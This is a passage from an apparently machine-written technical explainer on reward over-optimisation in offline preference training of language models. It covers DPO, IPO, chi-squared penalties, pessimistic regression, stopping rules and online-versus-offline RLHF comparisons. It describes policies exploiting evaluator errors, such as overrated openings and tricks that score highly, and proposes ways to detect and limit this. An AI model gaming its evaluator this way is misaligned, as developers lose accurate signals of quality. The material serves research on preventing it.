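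For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When β was set to let the model move furthest from its starting point, performance often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger ones, and its performance began to decline almost at once. The largest model was less prone to over-optimisation, particularly with IPO.

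Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the curves rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for that formula. Lower training loss did not reliably indicate better summaries, and for DPO and SLiC, neither did greater accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

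The decline can happen because many different policies fit the pairs equally well. Suppose the log contains two pairs for the shirt problem. An attempt opening with A beats one opening with B in the first pair and loses to one opening with B in the second. If training changes only the probabilities of the openings, DPO's loss is lowest when those of A and B have changed by the same factor. Cutting them from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.03 therefore minimises the loss, even if all the freed probability goes to D.

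In a real model, the shared parameters determine where the probability goes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that chose paths through a tree. After training on a single preference between two paths, the network gave substantial probability to paths outside the data under all three losses. They deliberately used very little data, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure its size in ordinary training.

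Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the KL penalty built into DPO does not prevent this. Let ρ be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) × average of ρ + (β²/8) × average of ρ².

The middle term rewards a larger gap, and the last term restrains it. If the current model writes the pairs, reducing the last term has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence. With stored pairs, this is true only while the model stays close to its starting point. Once it moves away, the last term restrains the probabilities of stored answers but does not directly limit those of other answers.

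Their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B fit this explanation. They trained it for two passes over summaries labelled by a gold reward model. With β at 0.01, most of the methods they compared peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing.

These tests involve summaries, whose quality is a matter of judgement. Correctness labels for maths are more reliable, but the same problem remains because most possible solutions are not in the log of checked solutions and so have no score.

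### When preferred answers become too likely

Oh and colleagues' tests of DPO showed that keeping the probability of preferred answers high does not guarantee better results. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC. They tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers in held-out data, and compared the answers each model generated for 433 prompts with those of other models.

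Results were usually best when preferred answers had intermediate probabilities. Making these answers more likely, or widening the gap between preferred and rejected ones, eventually reduced the estimated chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation. They found no significant correlation between answer length and the probability of preferred answers, so length did not explain the effect. A reward model judged the comparisons, so some of the differences may reflect its biases.

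A slightly lower probability for the preferred answers may leave more probability for other good ones. But if it falls too far, the model starts to favour tokens that people would not choose.

Shi and colleagues identified two signs that this is happening. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them, first rose and then fell. The turning point often coincided with peak performance. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens fell. The model then chose unlikely tokens more often, which can cause problems such as switching languages mid-answer.

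The best probability for preferred answers also depends on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models that gave these answers a higher probability did better, perhaps because exact recall matters more than variety there. Maths problems also have fixed answers but can be solved in many ways, so neither result shows how likely training should make a correct stored solution.

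## Limiting over-optimisation and choosing when to stop

Over-optimisation requires an error in the evaluator and a policy that can move far enough to exploit it. Developers can't find every error in advance, so most remedies limit how far training can move the policy towards answers that are rare in the log. Developers also have to decide when to stop training, and they can't do so from the log alone.

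### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The best KL-penalised policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(A/β), where A is the answer's advantage. With β at 0.05, this factor raised the probability of the shirt problem's overrated opening D from 1% to 52%.

The penalty rises much more slowly than this factor. It is only about seven times as large for always opening with D as for always opening with A, although the starting model writes A 50 times as often. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

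½ × average of (ρ − 1)²,

where ρ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and the average is over text from the reference policy. Always opening with A gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, and always opening with D gives 49.5, which is 99 times as much.

This divergence also limits the evaluator's average error on the new policy's text. That error equals the average, over the reference policy's text, of ρ times the evaluator's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on reference text, where C is the average of ρ over the new policy's text, which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. In the shirt example, the evaluator is wrong by 1 on 1% of the reference text, so its root-mean-square error is 0.1. Its average error is then at most 0.14 for a policy that always opens with A, and at most 1 for one that always opens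 with D, which is the evaluator's actual error on D.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the penalty by changing one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio, log ρ, with ρ + log ρ, and limits how large the difference between two answers can become. The best policy then satisfies

log ρ + ρ = (r − z)/β,

where r is the answer's score and z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When ρ is large, it grows roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of about 21. The corresponding limit for a KL penalty alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

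The method comes with a guarantee. After training on n preference pairs, the model's expected reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most about

K × √(C/n),

where C is the comparison policy's average ρ, and K depends on the range of rewards and the variety of policies the model can represent. The trained model is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the log covers well. Under this bound, matching a policy that always opens with A (C = 2) takes a fiftieth of the data needed to match one that always opens with D (C = 100). The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if the policy worth matching is common in the log.

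The guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated both answers in each pair, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model can represent the best policy for the new objective, and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a fixed range. K grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy to be matched. Developers don't know this coverage, and choosing β without it gives a weaker bound. The guarantee also defines quality by people's preferences, so it offers no protection if people consistently prefer confident wrong answers.

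Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct an example in which DPO fails at every β. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time and gives each of two other answers so rarely that a log of n pairs has a reasonable chance of containing neither. One of the rare answers is excellent and the other is worthless, but a log that contains neither can't be used to tell which is which. If the fitted reward is higher for the worthless answer, a model trained with a small β gives that answer often, while one trained with a large β stays too close to the reference policy. With χPO, the shortfall against the safe answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

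They also tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
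| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the difference between χPO and DPO was within the margin of error. A bad choice of β or training length hurt χPO much less than DPO, but χPO's best result was hardly better than DPO's. At the higher β, χPO also lost more than eight points between one pass and four, so it still needs a stopping rule.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested χPO with a 3-billion-parameter model and found mixed results. On conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred χPO's answers over the dataset's 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, χPO won 6.85% of comparisons and DPO won 5.81%. Neither team tested mathematical reasoning.

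### Caution that comes from the baseline

Some methods for reasoning are already more cautious than their formulas suggest. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, analyse losses like OAPL's, which fit the model's log-ratios to advantages on text from an older model:

average of (β log ρ − A)².

If the model could meet every target, ρ would equal exp(A/β). But the new probabilities have to add up to 1, which may be impossible if all the targets are met. At the best compromise, no small transfer of probability between two answers can reduce the loss. This makes (A/β − log ρ)/ρ the same for every answer, and calling that common value τ gives

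log ρ + τρ = A/β.

This is the usual exponential policy when τ is 0, but large ratios grow much more slowly when τ is positive. For example, if A/β is 5 and τ is 1, ρ is about 3.7, since 3.7 plus its logarithm is about 5. The exponential formula gives 148. Sakhi and colleagues call the result a Lambert-tempered policy, after the function that solves the equation. It has the same form as χPO's best policy when τ is 1.

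Subtracting the average score from every score makes τ positive, unless all the scores are equal. The advantages average zero after the subtraction, so the average of exp(A/β) is more than 1, because the exponential curve bends upwards. Meeting every target would therefore make the new probabilities add up to more than 1, and a positive τ brings the total back down.

In the shirt example with D overrated, the evaluator's average score is 0.535, so the advantage is 0.265 for A and 0.465 for D. With β at 0.05, the targets would multiply A's probability by about 200 and D's by about 10,900, and the resulting values would sum to 210. The KL-penalised policy divides everything by 210, which leaves D the most probable. The regression instead reduces the largest ratios most, because slightly lowering the logarithm of a large ratio frees a lot of probability. In the solution, τ is about 2.6, A's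 probability is multiplied by 1.84, and D's is multiplied by only 3.2.

The table compares three targets at β = 0.05. The middle columns use the evaluator that scores D at 1.0, and the last two columns use an evaluator that scores D correctly but scores opening B at 0.9 instead of 0.1. As before, training changes only the first step, and true success starts at 0.525.

| Target | Probability of D | True success, D overrated | Probability of B | True success, B overrated |
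|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Regression on mean-centred advantages | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Both cautious targets work well when the overrated opening is rare. When it is common, they reduce the damage but still leave the model worse than it was before training. B starts with a probability of 0.30, so doubling that probability is enough to make B the most common opening, and neither target prevents this. Developers have to find common errors by reading attempts, and then correct the evaluator.

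The two cautious targets differ more when β is very small. At β = 0.005, the chi-squared version gives D a probability of 0.38, while the regression still gives it about 0.03. As β shrinks, the regression's τ grows, and each opening's probability approaches a value proportional to its starting probability times its advantage, or zero if the opening is below average. A rare opening therefore can't get most of the probability unless nearly all the common ones are below average.

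The same rule also holds back rare openings that should become more common. If D really did lead to a correct answer every time, the KL-penalised policy would succeed 90% of the time and the regression policy 79%. The regression policy would then be 11 points worse, whereas it is 38 points better when D is worthless.

This kind of caution matters most for graded scores, such as a value model's estimates. If an answer checker gives only 0 or 1, a wrong answer that it accepts can't score higher than a right one, so training raises the probability of both by the same factor. If the checker wrongly accepted every answer that opens with D, D's probability would rise only from 1% to about 2%, even with β close to zero.

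The analysis also assumes unlimited text from the old model. A log of eight attempts usually doesn't include D, in which case the loss has no term for D and doesn't directly keep it rare.

### Testing the cautious regression

In ordinary policy-gradient training, subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. Here, doing so changes the policy that training aims for. OAPL's original formula subtracts β times the log of the average exponential, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that with groups of limited size this makes τ zero or negative. A negative τ gives a target that is even more aggressive than the exponential one and very sensitive to small errors in the advantages. The proof assumes that each answer belongs to the group used to compute its baseline.

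In practice, OAPL's developers calculate advantages with a much larger β than they use in the regression, as Brantley and colleagues do. This departs from the original theory, but it brings the advantages close to mean-centred ones and tends to make τ positive, which may explain why it works well. Sakhi and colleagues propose a simpler rule, which subtracts the group's average score and then adds β. It guarantees a τ of at least 1 without a second β to tune. In the shirt example, τ was already 2.6, so the rule only lowers D's probability from 3.2% to 2.9%.

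They tested the rule by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems, using groups of four answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, written by a lagging copy of the model. They evaluated it on four sets of maths problems combined. With a lag of 32 updates, their rule stayed stable at β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. OAPL became unstable at the smaller values, and its answers lost variety as its accuracy fell. At lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, their rule reached higher accuracy than OAPL and kept the variety of answers steadier.

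However, they ran OAPL with the same β in both places, which leaves out the adjustment that, according to their theory, makes OAPL stable. OAPL's developers had reported stable training with the generating copy updated only every 100 steps. The comparison supports the warning about the original formula, but it doesn't show that the new rule is better than OAPL as people normally use it. The results appear only as curves. The experiment also doesn't test a fixed log, because the model kept receiving newer text.

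The instability may also have a simpler explanation. For a group with two right and two wrong answers and β at 0.001, OAPL's original formula gives the right answers an advantage of 0.0007 and the wrong ones −0.9993, so the first updates push almost entirely against wrong answers. The new rule gives 0.501 and −0.499. The tests of FPA and TOPR showed that unbalanced pushes against wrong answers can damage right ones, and this could cause a collapse whatever the value of τ.

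### Weighting stored pairs

Another way to restrain DPO is to give less weight to stored answers that the current model would no longer write. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by

ρ(preferred answer) × ρ(rejected answer),

with an upper limit on the result. If the preferred answer has become half as likely as it was and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the pair's weight is 0.05. Without the upper limit, and if the reference policy wrote the pairs and can write everything the new model can, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on fresh pairs from the current model. Its built-in restraint then works like a real KL penalty even after the model has moved far from its starting point.

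On the Anthropic conversations, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 71.1% to 74.0%. The gains over DPO on general instructions were small. The score rose from 5.81% to 6.33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where χPO did better than both, and from 5.39 to 5.44 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations.

On summarisation, the method's main benefit was that the model stopped drifting on its own. With weak regularisation, its KL divergence settled at about 30, while the DPO model kept drifting and got worse. Most stored answers become less likely as training continues, so their weights shrink and the updates get smaller. But the weights depend only on probabilities, not on answer quality, so training can stop before or after the best point. The weights also can't correct a wrong label.

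Some developers instead penalise a particular exploit, most often excessive length. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, its summaries still got worse as the model moved further from its starting point, so longer answers were only one of the ways training could go wrong.

### Lower bounds and ensembles

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism usually means optimising a deliberately low estimate of each action's value. A simple version subtracts 1/√n from an action's average score, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log.

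Suppose a log has 100 attempts at the shirt problem, of which 50 open with A and one opens with D, and the evaluator scores A at 0.8 and D at 1.0. After subtracting the penalty for limited data, A's lower estimate is 0.8 − 0.14 = 0.66 and D's is 1 − 1 = 0, so training would favour A. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, the penalties shrink to 0.01 for A and 0.1 for D, so D's lower estimate of 0.90 exceeds A's 0.79. The penalty protects against having too little data, but it doesn't correct a consistent error in the evaluator, which looks more certain as the data grows.

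Counting also fails for long solutions, because almost every partial solution appears only once. Developers can instead train several value models or reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If five models each had an independent 10% chance of overrating D, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. But models trained on the same labels make correlated errors. If the labels favour confident writing, all five models are likely to learn that preference, and developers will see no disagreement to warn them. An ensemble is therefore more useful against guesses about unfamiliar text than against a bias in the labels.

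### When wrong scores do little harm

Offline training can succeed even when every reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 systems on simulated control tasks. For many of these systems, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On several tasks, systems trained on the wrong rewards did much better than the behaviour policy or a system that imitated it. When the task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, some systems trained on wrong rewards did better than others trained on the right ones.

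Li, Misra and colleagues explain this by pessimism and how people collect data. A recording of the hopping robot stops when the robot falls, so long recordings contain good hopping. A pessimistic method treats anything outside the log as bad, so it learns to avoid falling whatever the rewards are. They call this a "survival instinct". It helped little in a running task where all the recordings had the same length. It was also weaker on logs from many different policies, which offered many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor. A more varied log can therefore make training more sensitive to wrong scores.

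A log of language-model attempts may lack this protection. If the log contains only correct solutions, staying close to it is safe and the scores hardly matter. But Lu and colleagues' log had more wrong answers than right ones, so a model could stay within it and still answer badly. Many methods for language models, including DPO, also lack the strong pessimism that produced the effect.

Li, Misra and colleagues recommend also training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control, to find out how much of the result comes from the data alone. Developers of reasoning models could train a second copy of the model on the same log with the scores shuffled. If it improves nearly as much as the first, most of the gain came from exposure to the text rather than from learning which attempts were better.

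### Why the log can't show when to stop

The cheapest way to choose a stopping point would be to estimate each checkpoint's accuracy, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model during training, from the log itself. *Off-policy evaluation* does this by weighting each stored attempt:

estimated score = average of r × π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where μ is the behaviour policy. If the new model is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to write an attempt, the attempt counts double. The estimate is correct on average if the log comes from μ and μ can write everything that π can.

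The weight of a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound and a few attempts can determine the whole estimate. If the new model makes each token 1% more likely, the weight of a 1,000-token attempt is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, compared with about 0.00004 if it makes each token 1% less likely.

Real ratios vary in both directions and partly cancel, but the weighted log can still lose most of its information when attempts are long. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000-token attempts, the weighted log is then only as informative as a fresh sample 8% of its size. With 10,000-token attempts, that share falls to about one in 70 billion. PCL-Reasoner-V1.5's answers to competition problems average more than 30,000 tokens.

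Capping the weights makes the estimate less noisy but biases it, and no weighting can account for answers missing from the log. Suppose training has produced the KL-penalised policy, which opens with A 48% of the time and D 52%, but no logged attempt opens with D. Developers often divide the estimate by the average weight to reduce noise. Here that gives an estimated success rate of 0.80, although the true rate is 0.38, because only attempts that open with A have non-zero weight. In this small example, an average weight of about 0.48 instead of 1 would be a warning, but with long attempts the average is too noisy to rely on.

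Estimating accuracy with the value model used in training avoids these weights, but training may have exploited that model's errors. Training loss and accuracy on stored pairs are also unreliable guides. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a weak link between pair accuracy and summary quality for IPO, but it disappeared among models of the same size, which is the comparison that matters when choosing a checkpoint.

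### A routine for checking and stopping

Developers therefore need fresh answers to judge the model, even if they use none for training. Generating one answer to each of 500 problems at ten checkpoints takes 5,000 answers, about a tenth of the 48,544 that Lu and colleagues generated for their log. The test problems should resemble those the model will face, and neither they nor close copies should appear in the log. The sampling settings and length limit should match normal use.

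An evaluator that training has not used should score these answers. For code, it could be a separate set of tests. For maths, it could be an exact checker if a reward model or judge supplied the training scores. A second reward model trained on the same labels is a poor choice, because it probably shares the first one's errors. If the average score from the training evaluator keeps rising while the average from the independent one falls, over-optimisation is the likely cause.

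Someone should also read some of the answers that the training evaluator scores highly. If 3% of these high-scoring answers use a particular trick, a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing at least one example, and a sample of 100 has a 95% chance.

Checks need to start early because the weakly regularised summarisation models often peaked after a quarter of a pass. Ten evenly spaced checks per pass would usually include one close to such a peak.

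Small differences in accuracy between checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better. On 500 problems with a true accuracy of 50%, one answer per problem gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems makes comparisons more precise. If two checkpoints are equally good but differ on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. A 30-problem competition gives a standard error of about nine points for a single checkpoint, which is far too large for choosing when to stop.

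Developers should write down the stopping rule before training, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. One reasonable rule when testing on 500 problems is to stop after two checks in a row show accuracy at least three points below the best so far, then return to the best checkpoint. Three points is about two standard errors, so chance alone will seldom trigger the rule. If no checkpoint beats the starting model by three points, they should keep the starting model.

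The chosen checkpoint's score will still be slightly too high because developers picked it for having the highest score. With ten equally good checkpoints and the error above, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The final accuracy should be measured on a separate set of problems that played no part in choosing the checkpoint, β or any other setting.

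## Comparison with online preference-based alignment

Developers who train offline need fresh answers to check their model, but they don't train on them. Online training learns from fresh answers too. When the goal is a model whose answers people prefer, it usually works like this:

1. People compare pairs of stored answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices.
2. The current model answers a batch of prompts.
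3. The reward model scores the answers.
4. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, usually with a KL penalty.
5. The updated model answers the next batch, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates new answers throughout training. A long run may produce hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to judge easily, so a reward model usually scores them instead. The reward model learned people's preferences from a fixed set of comparisons, so the scores for new answers still depend on human judgements collected beforehand, just as they would with an offline log.

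### Fresh text and preferences are separate choices

Developers can train on newly generated or stored text, and they can score it by comparing answers or by checking each one, and all four combinations exist.

| | Stored text | Fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between answers | DPO on a fixed set of comparisons | PPO with a reward model |
| Checked answers or estimated values | OREO, FPA | GRPO with an answer checker |

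A study that compares DPO on stored human preferences with GRPO using an answer checker can't show whether a difference in results comes from training on newly sampled text or from replacing human preferences with the checker.

When an answer is simply right or wrong, preferences carry less information than checked answers. Suppose two attempts at the shirt problem end at $34 and $10. A person choosing between them would probably pick $34, which is closer to the correct $33, and DPO would then raise the probability of that wrong answer relative to the other. A checker would score both 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards affects the choice, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Comparisons therefore can't show whether any answer is good enough, but they also work for summaries, advice and other text that no program can check.

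### A test that changed only the text

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early test of whether newly generated text helps. It uses four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from the Chat Arena website. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair in place of human raters.

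Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to these pairs. For online training, the researchers trained a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. This proxy labelled new answers from the current policy, and training applied the same IPO loss to them. Both methods therefore got all their preference information from the same pairs. For evaluation, the golden model compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent.

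Both methods over-optimised, with win rates that rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training but used one setting online, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. But they matched the methods by KL divergence rather than by computation, and online training needs extra computation to generate text and train the proxy.

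They then tested five possible causes of the gap.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online text covers more kinds of answer | Save all the text from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The stored answers are poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are poor at judging pairs | Compare their accuracy on pairs with their win rates | Little correlation |
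| The loss contrasts two answers | Imitate the preferred answer instead | Gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

None of these explains the whole gap. The shuffling test is the most informative, because training on the saved text in its original order would repeat the online run. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped markedly with more thorough shuffling. Training seems to benefit from text that arrives at roughly the time the model would write it, but the text need not come from the latest version. Coverage mattered more when the loss only imitated preferred answers. With that loss, the shuffled text worked about as well as online training.

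Offline training improved little on its starting model when both answers in each pair came from the finished online policy, even though that policy was far better than the starting model. Pairs worked best when the starting model had written at least one of the two answers. A comparison between two answers that the model would rarely write gives it little guidance about those it does write. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' finding that models learn well from their own attempts. The result only applies to losses that contrast answers, so imitating a stronger model can still work well.

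Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies classified pairs better but generated worse answers. A policy can classify a pair by which answer training has made more likely relative to the other. Offline policies picked the preferred answer in 60–70% of the stored pairs, while online policies did no better than chance. To see how a policy can classify well but generate badly, suppose training on the shirt problem cut the probability of opening A from 0.5 to 0.05 and that of opening B from 0.3 to 0.003. The policy would rank A above B, yet it would write A in only about one of twenty attempts. The preferred answers lost probability in all the experiments, with the largest losses in offline training.

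The experiments tested only preferences. They used T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, and a golden model that only imitates human judgement. Online training should have a clearer advantage with an answer checker, because the checker gives information about each new answer that the log lacks, while a proxy trained on the log can only extrapolate from it.

### Why fresh text helps

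If the proxy adds no new information about what people prefer, it is odd that fresh text helps at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, online training is a less direct way to reach the same policy as DPO. DPO treats the policy's own log-ratios as rewards. If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards, fitting either to the same comparisons gives the same rewards, and the best KL-penalised policy for the reward model is the one DPO has already found. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and a policy class that contains the best policy, so any gap between the two methods in practice must come from something these assumptions leave out.

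One possible explanation for the difference between online and offline methods is how well their losses control the probability of text outside the log. According to Swamy and colleagues' summary, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO need a log with wider coverage than online methods do, because they can't otherwise keep the policy close to the reference policy. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, the third of which the reference policy never writes. DPO can reach its lowest loss with a policy that gives the answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, because a policy that never writes the second answer ranks the first above it perfectly. PPO can't arrive at this policy, because any probability on the third answer would make the KL penalty infinite. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability,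 so their penalty would be large but finite.

The shuffling test does not refute this explanation. The shuffled log contained the answers that the online policy wrote while training to a good result, but an offline policy may drift towards answers that the online policy never produced, and the log would have no data to correct this.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that weak control over text outside the dataset explains the whole gap between online and offline methods. They note that adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on newly sampled text does not fully close the gap, and that some methods do well with no penalty. Their own experiment found a gap even when online and offline training used the same loss and the same built-in regularization. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because DPO's built-in regularization works better on text from the starting model than on text from other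 sources.

The experiment used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline training used stored human comparisons. For online training, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Both kinds of training used the same starting model, settings and number of steps. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries on average over three runs.

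The starting model apparently wrote all these summaries before the training round began, so Lanchantin and colleagues would call the procedure offline. In another test, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human dataset with pairs that the starting model had written and GPT-4o had labelled. Offline DPO then did about as well as their online method, but a further round with new summaries from the DPO-trained model still brought an improvement. The model therefore seems to learn more from text it would write itself, and to gain again from new text after it has changed. A fixed log can provide text from the starting model but not from the changed one.

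Swamy and colleagues prefer a different explanation, based on the idea that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For the shirt problem, a reward model only has to identify a good solution, whereas a policy has to generate every step. If simple reward models need fewer examples, a reward model may learn the right rule from a log that is too small to train the policy directly. Online training then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set.

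Several results fit this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than policies acting as reward models, even when both started from the same model and trained on the same data. In best-of-n selection, a reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear benefit. Generating text for nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. However, Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their experiments also cover only one task.

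The explanation applies less directly to maths with an answer checker, where nobody has to learn the reward. The advantage of fresh text is easier to understand there, because the checker can correct the model's new mistakes.

### Tasks with and without a checker

Lanchantin and colleagues tested both kinds of task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and DPO trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For general requests, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored the answers with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

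The table gives accuracy on held-out problems from NuminaMath, a large maths collection, and results on two tests where a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Training | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, generating copy updated every 10 steps | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
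| Online DPO | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's gain on all three tests. GRPO, which uses a different loss, scored slightly below online DPO on maths, and each did better on one of the other two tests. In these experiments, most of the improvement over offline DPO came from generating new text during training, with either loss.

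Training on text generated by an older copy of the model worked better for maths than for general requests. Updating that copy every 100 steps gave 39.3% on NuminaMath, almost the same as online training. For general requests, training with a 100-step interval was too unstable with the settings used. Even with a 10-step interval, the model scored about seven points lower than online DPO on Arena-Hard, though almost the same on AlpacaEval. One possible reason is that there were so few prompts that 32 steps covered them all.

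Here the starting model generated the offline text, so unfamiliar answers can't explain the shortfall. A better offline method than DPO, such as FPA, might still have closed some of the gap on maths.

### Three hours against seventeen

Oh and colleagues compared FPA with two online methods, GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a version of GRPO that keeps sampling until each batch contains only questions with both right and wrong attempts, and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. All three methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used the same maths training questions and ran on two Nvidia H200 processors. FPA reached 73% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in about three hours, including one hour to generate the log. DAPO needed about 17 hours to reach a similar score.

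The FPA score is fairly reliable, since three runs with different random seeds averaged 73.3%. The time ratio of almost six to one is less reliable, because Oh and colleagues list one configuration and one seed for the online methods, with a learning rate a fifth of FPA's. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between losses, but this lower one could have slowed the online runs. Reducing the learning rate of the plain offline method by the same factor lowered its average accuracy from 46.3% to 43.8%.

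The three hours also exclude tuning. The researchers tried six values of λ for this model. At two hours per run, this would bring FPA's total to 13 hours, before any search over learning rates. The log still saves time because every setting can reuse it, whereas six 17-hour DAPO runs would take 102 hours.

The comparison measures the time to reach one score on one benchmark, so it can't show which method would eventually be more accurate. MATH500 comes from the same collection as the training questions, which makes it weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, while PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 averages more than 30,000 on competition problems. Two processors are also too few for the arrangements that large systems use to run generation and training at the same time. The result shows that a small team can get a good model quickly from a fixed log, but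 the sixfold saving might not hold for a large model with long answers.

### Online systems that train on old text

In the simplest online system, training waits for the slowest answer in each batch. Large systems often avoid this delay through asynchronous training, in which some processors generate answers while others update the model. As a result, the model trains on answers from a somewhat older version of itself.

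In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) divide the lag into the part that builds up while an answer is being written and the part added while it waits to be used in training. Suppose versions 10 to 14 of a model each write a fifth of a long answer, and training uses it at version 17. When the answer is complete, its tokens are two versions old on average. Waiting adds three more, so the average lag is five versions.

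Tests with Qwen3-8B limited how old an answer could be when used for training. Larger limits slowed learning in the first 400 updates, most clearly at a limit of eight. With strict limits, however, either answer generation or training must sometimes wait. Discarding the oldest answers also risks skewing the remaining data towards easy problems, since long answers take more time to generate and often belong to harder ones.

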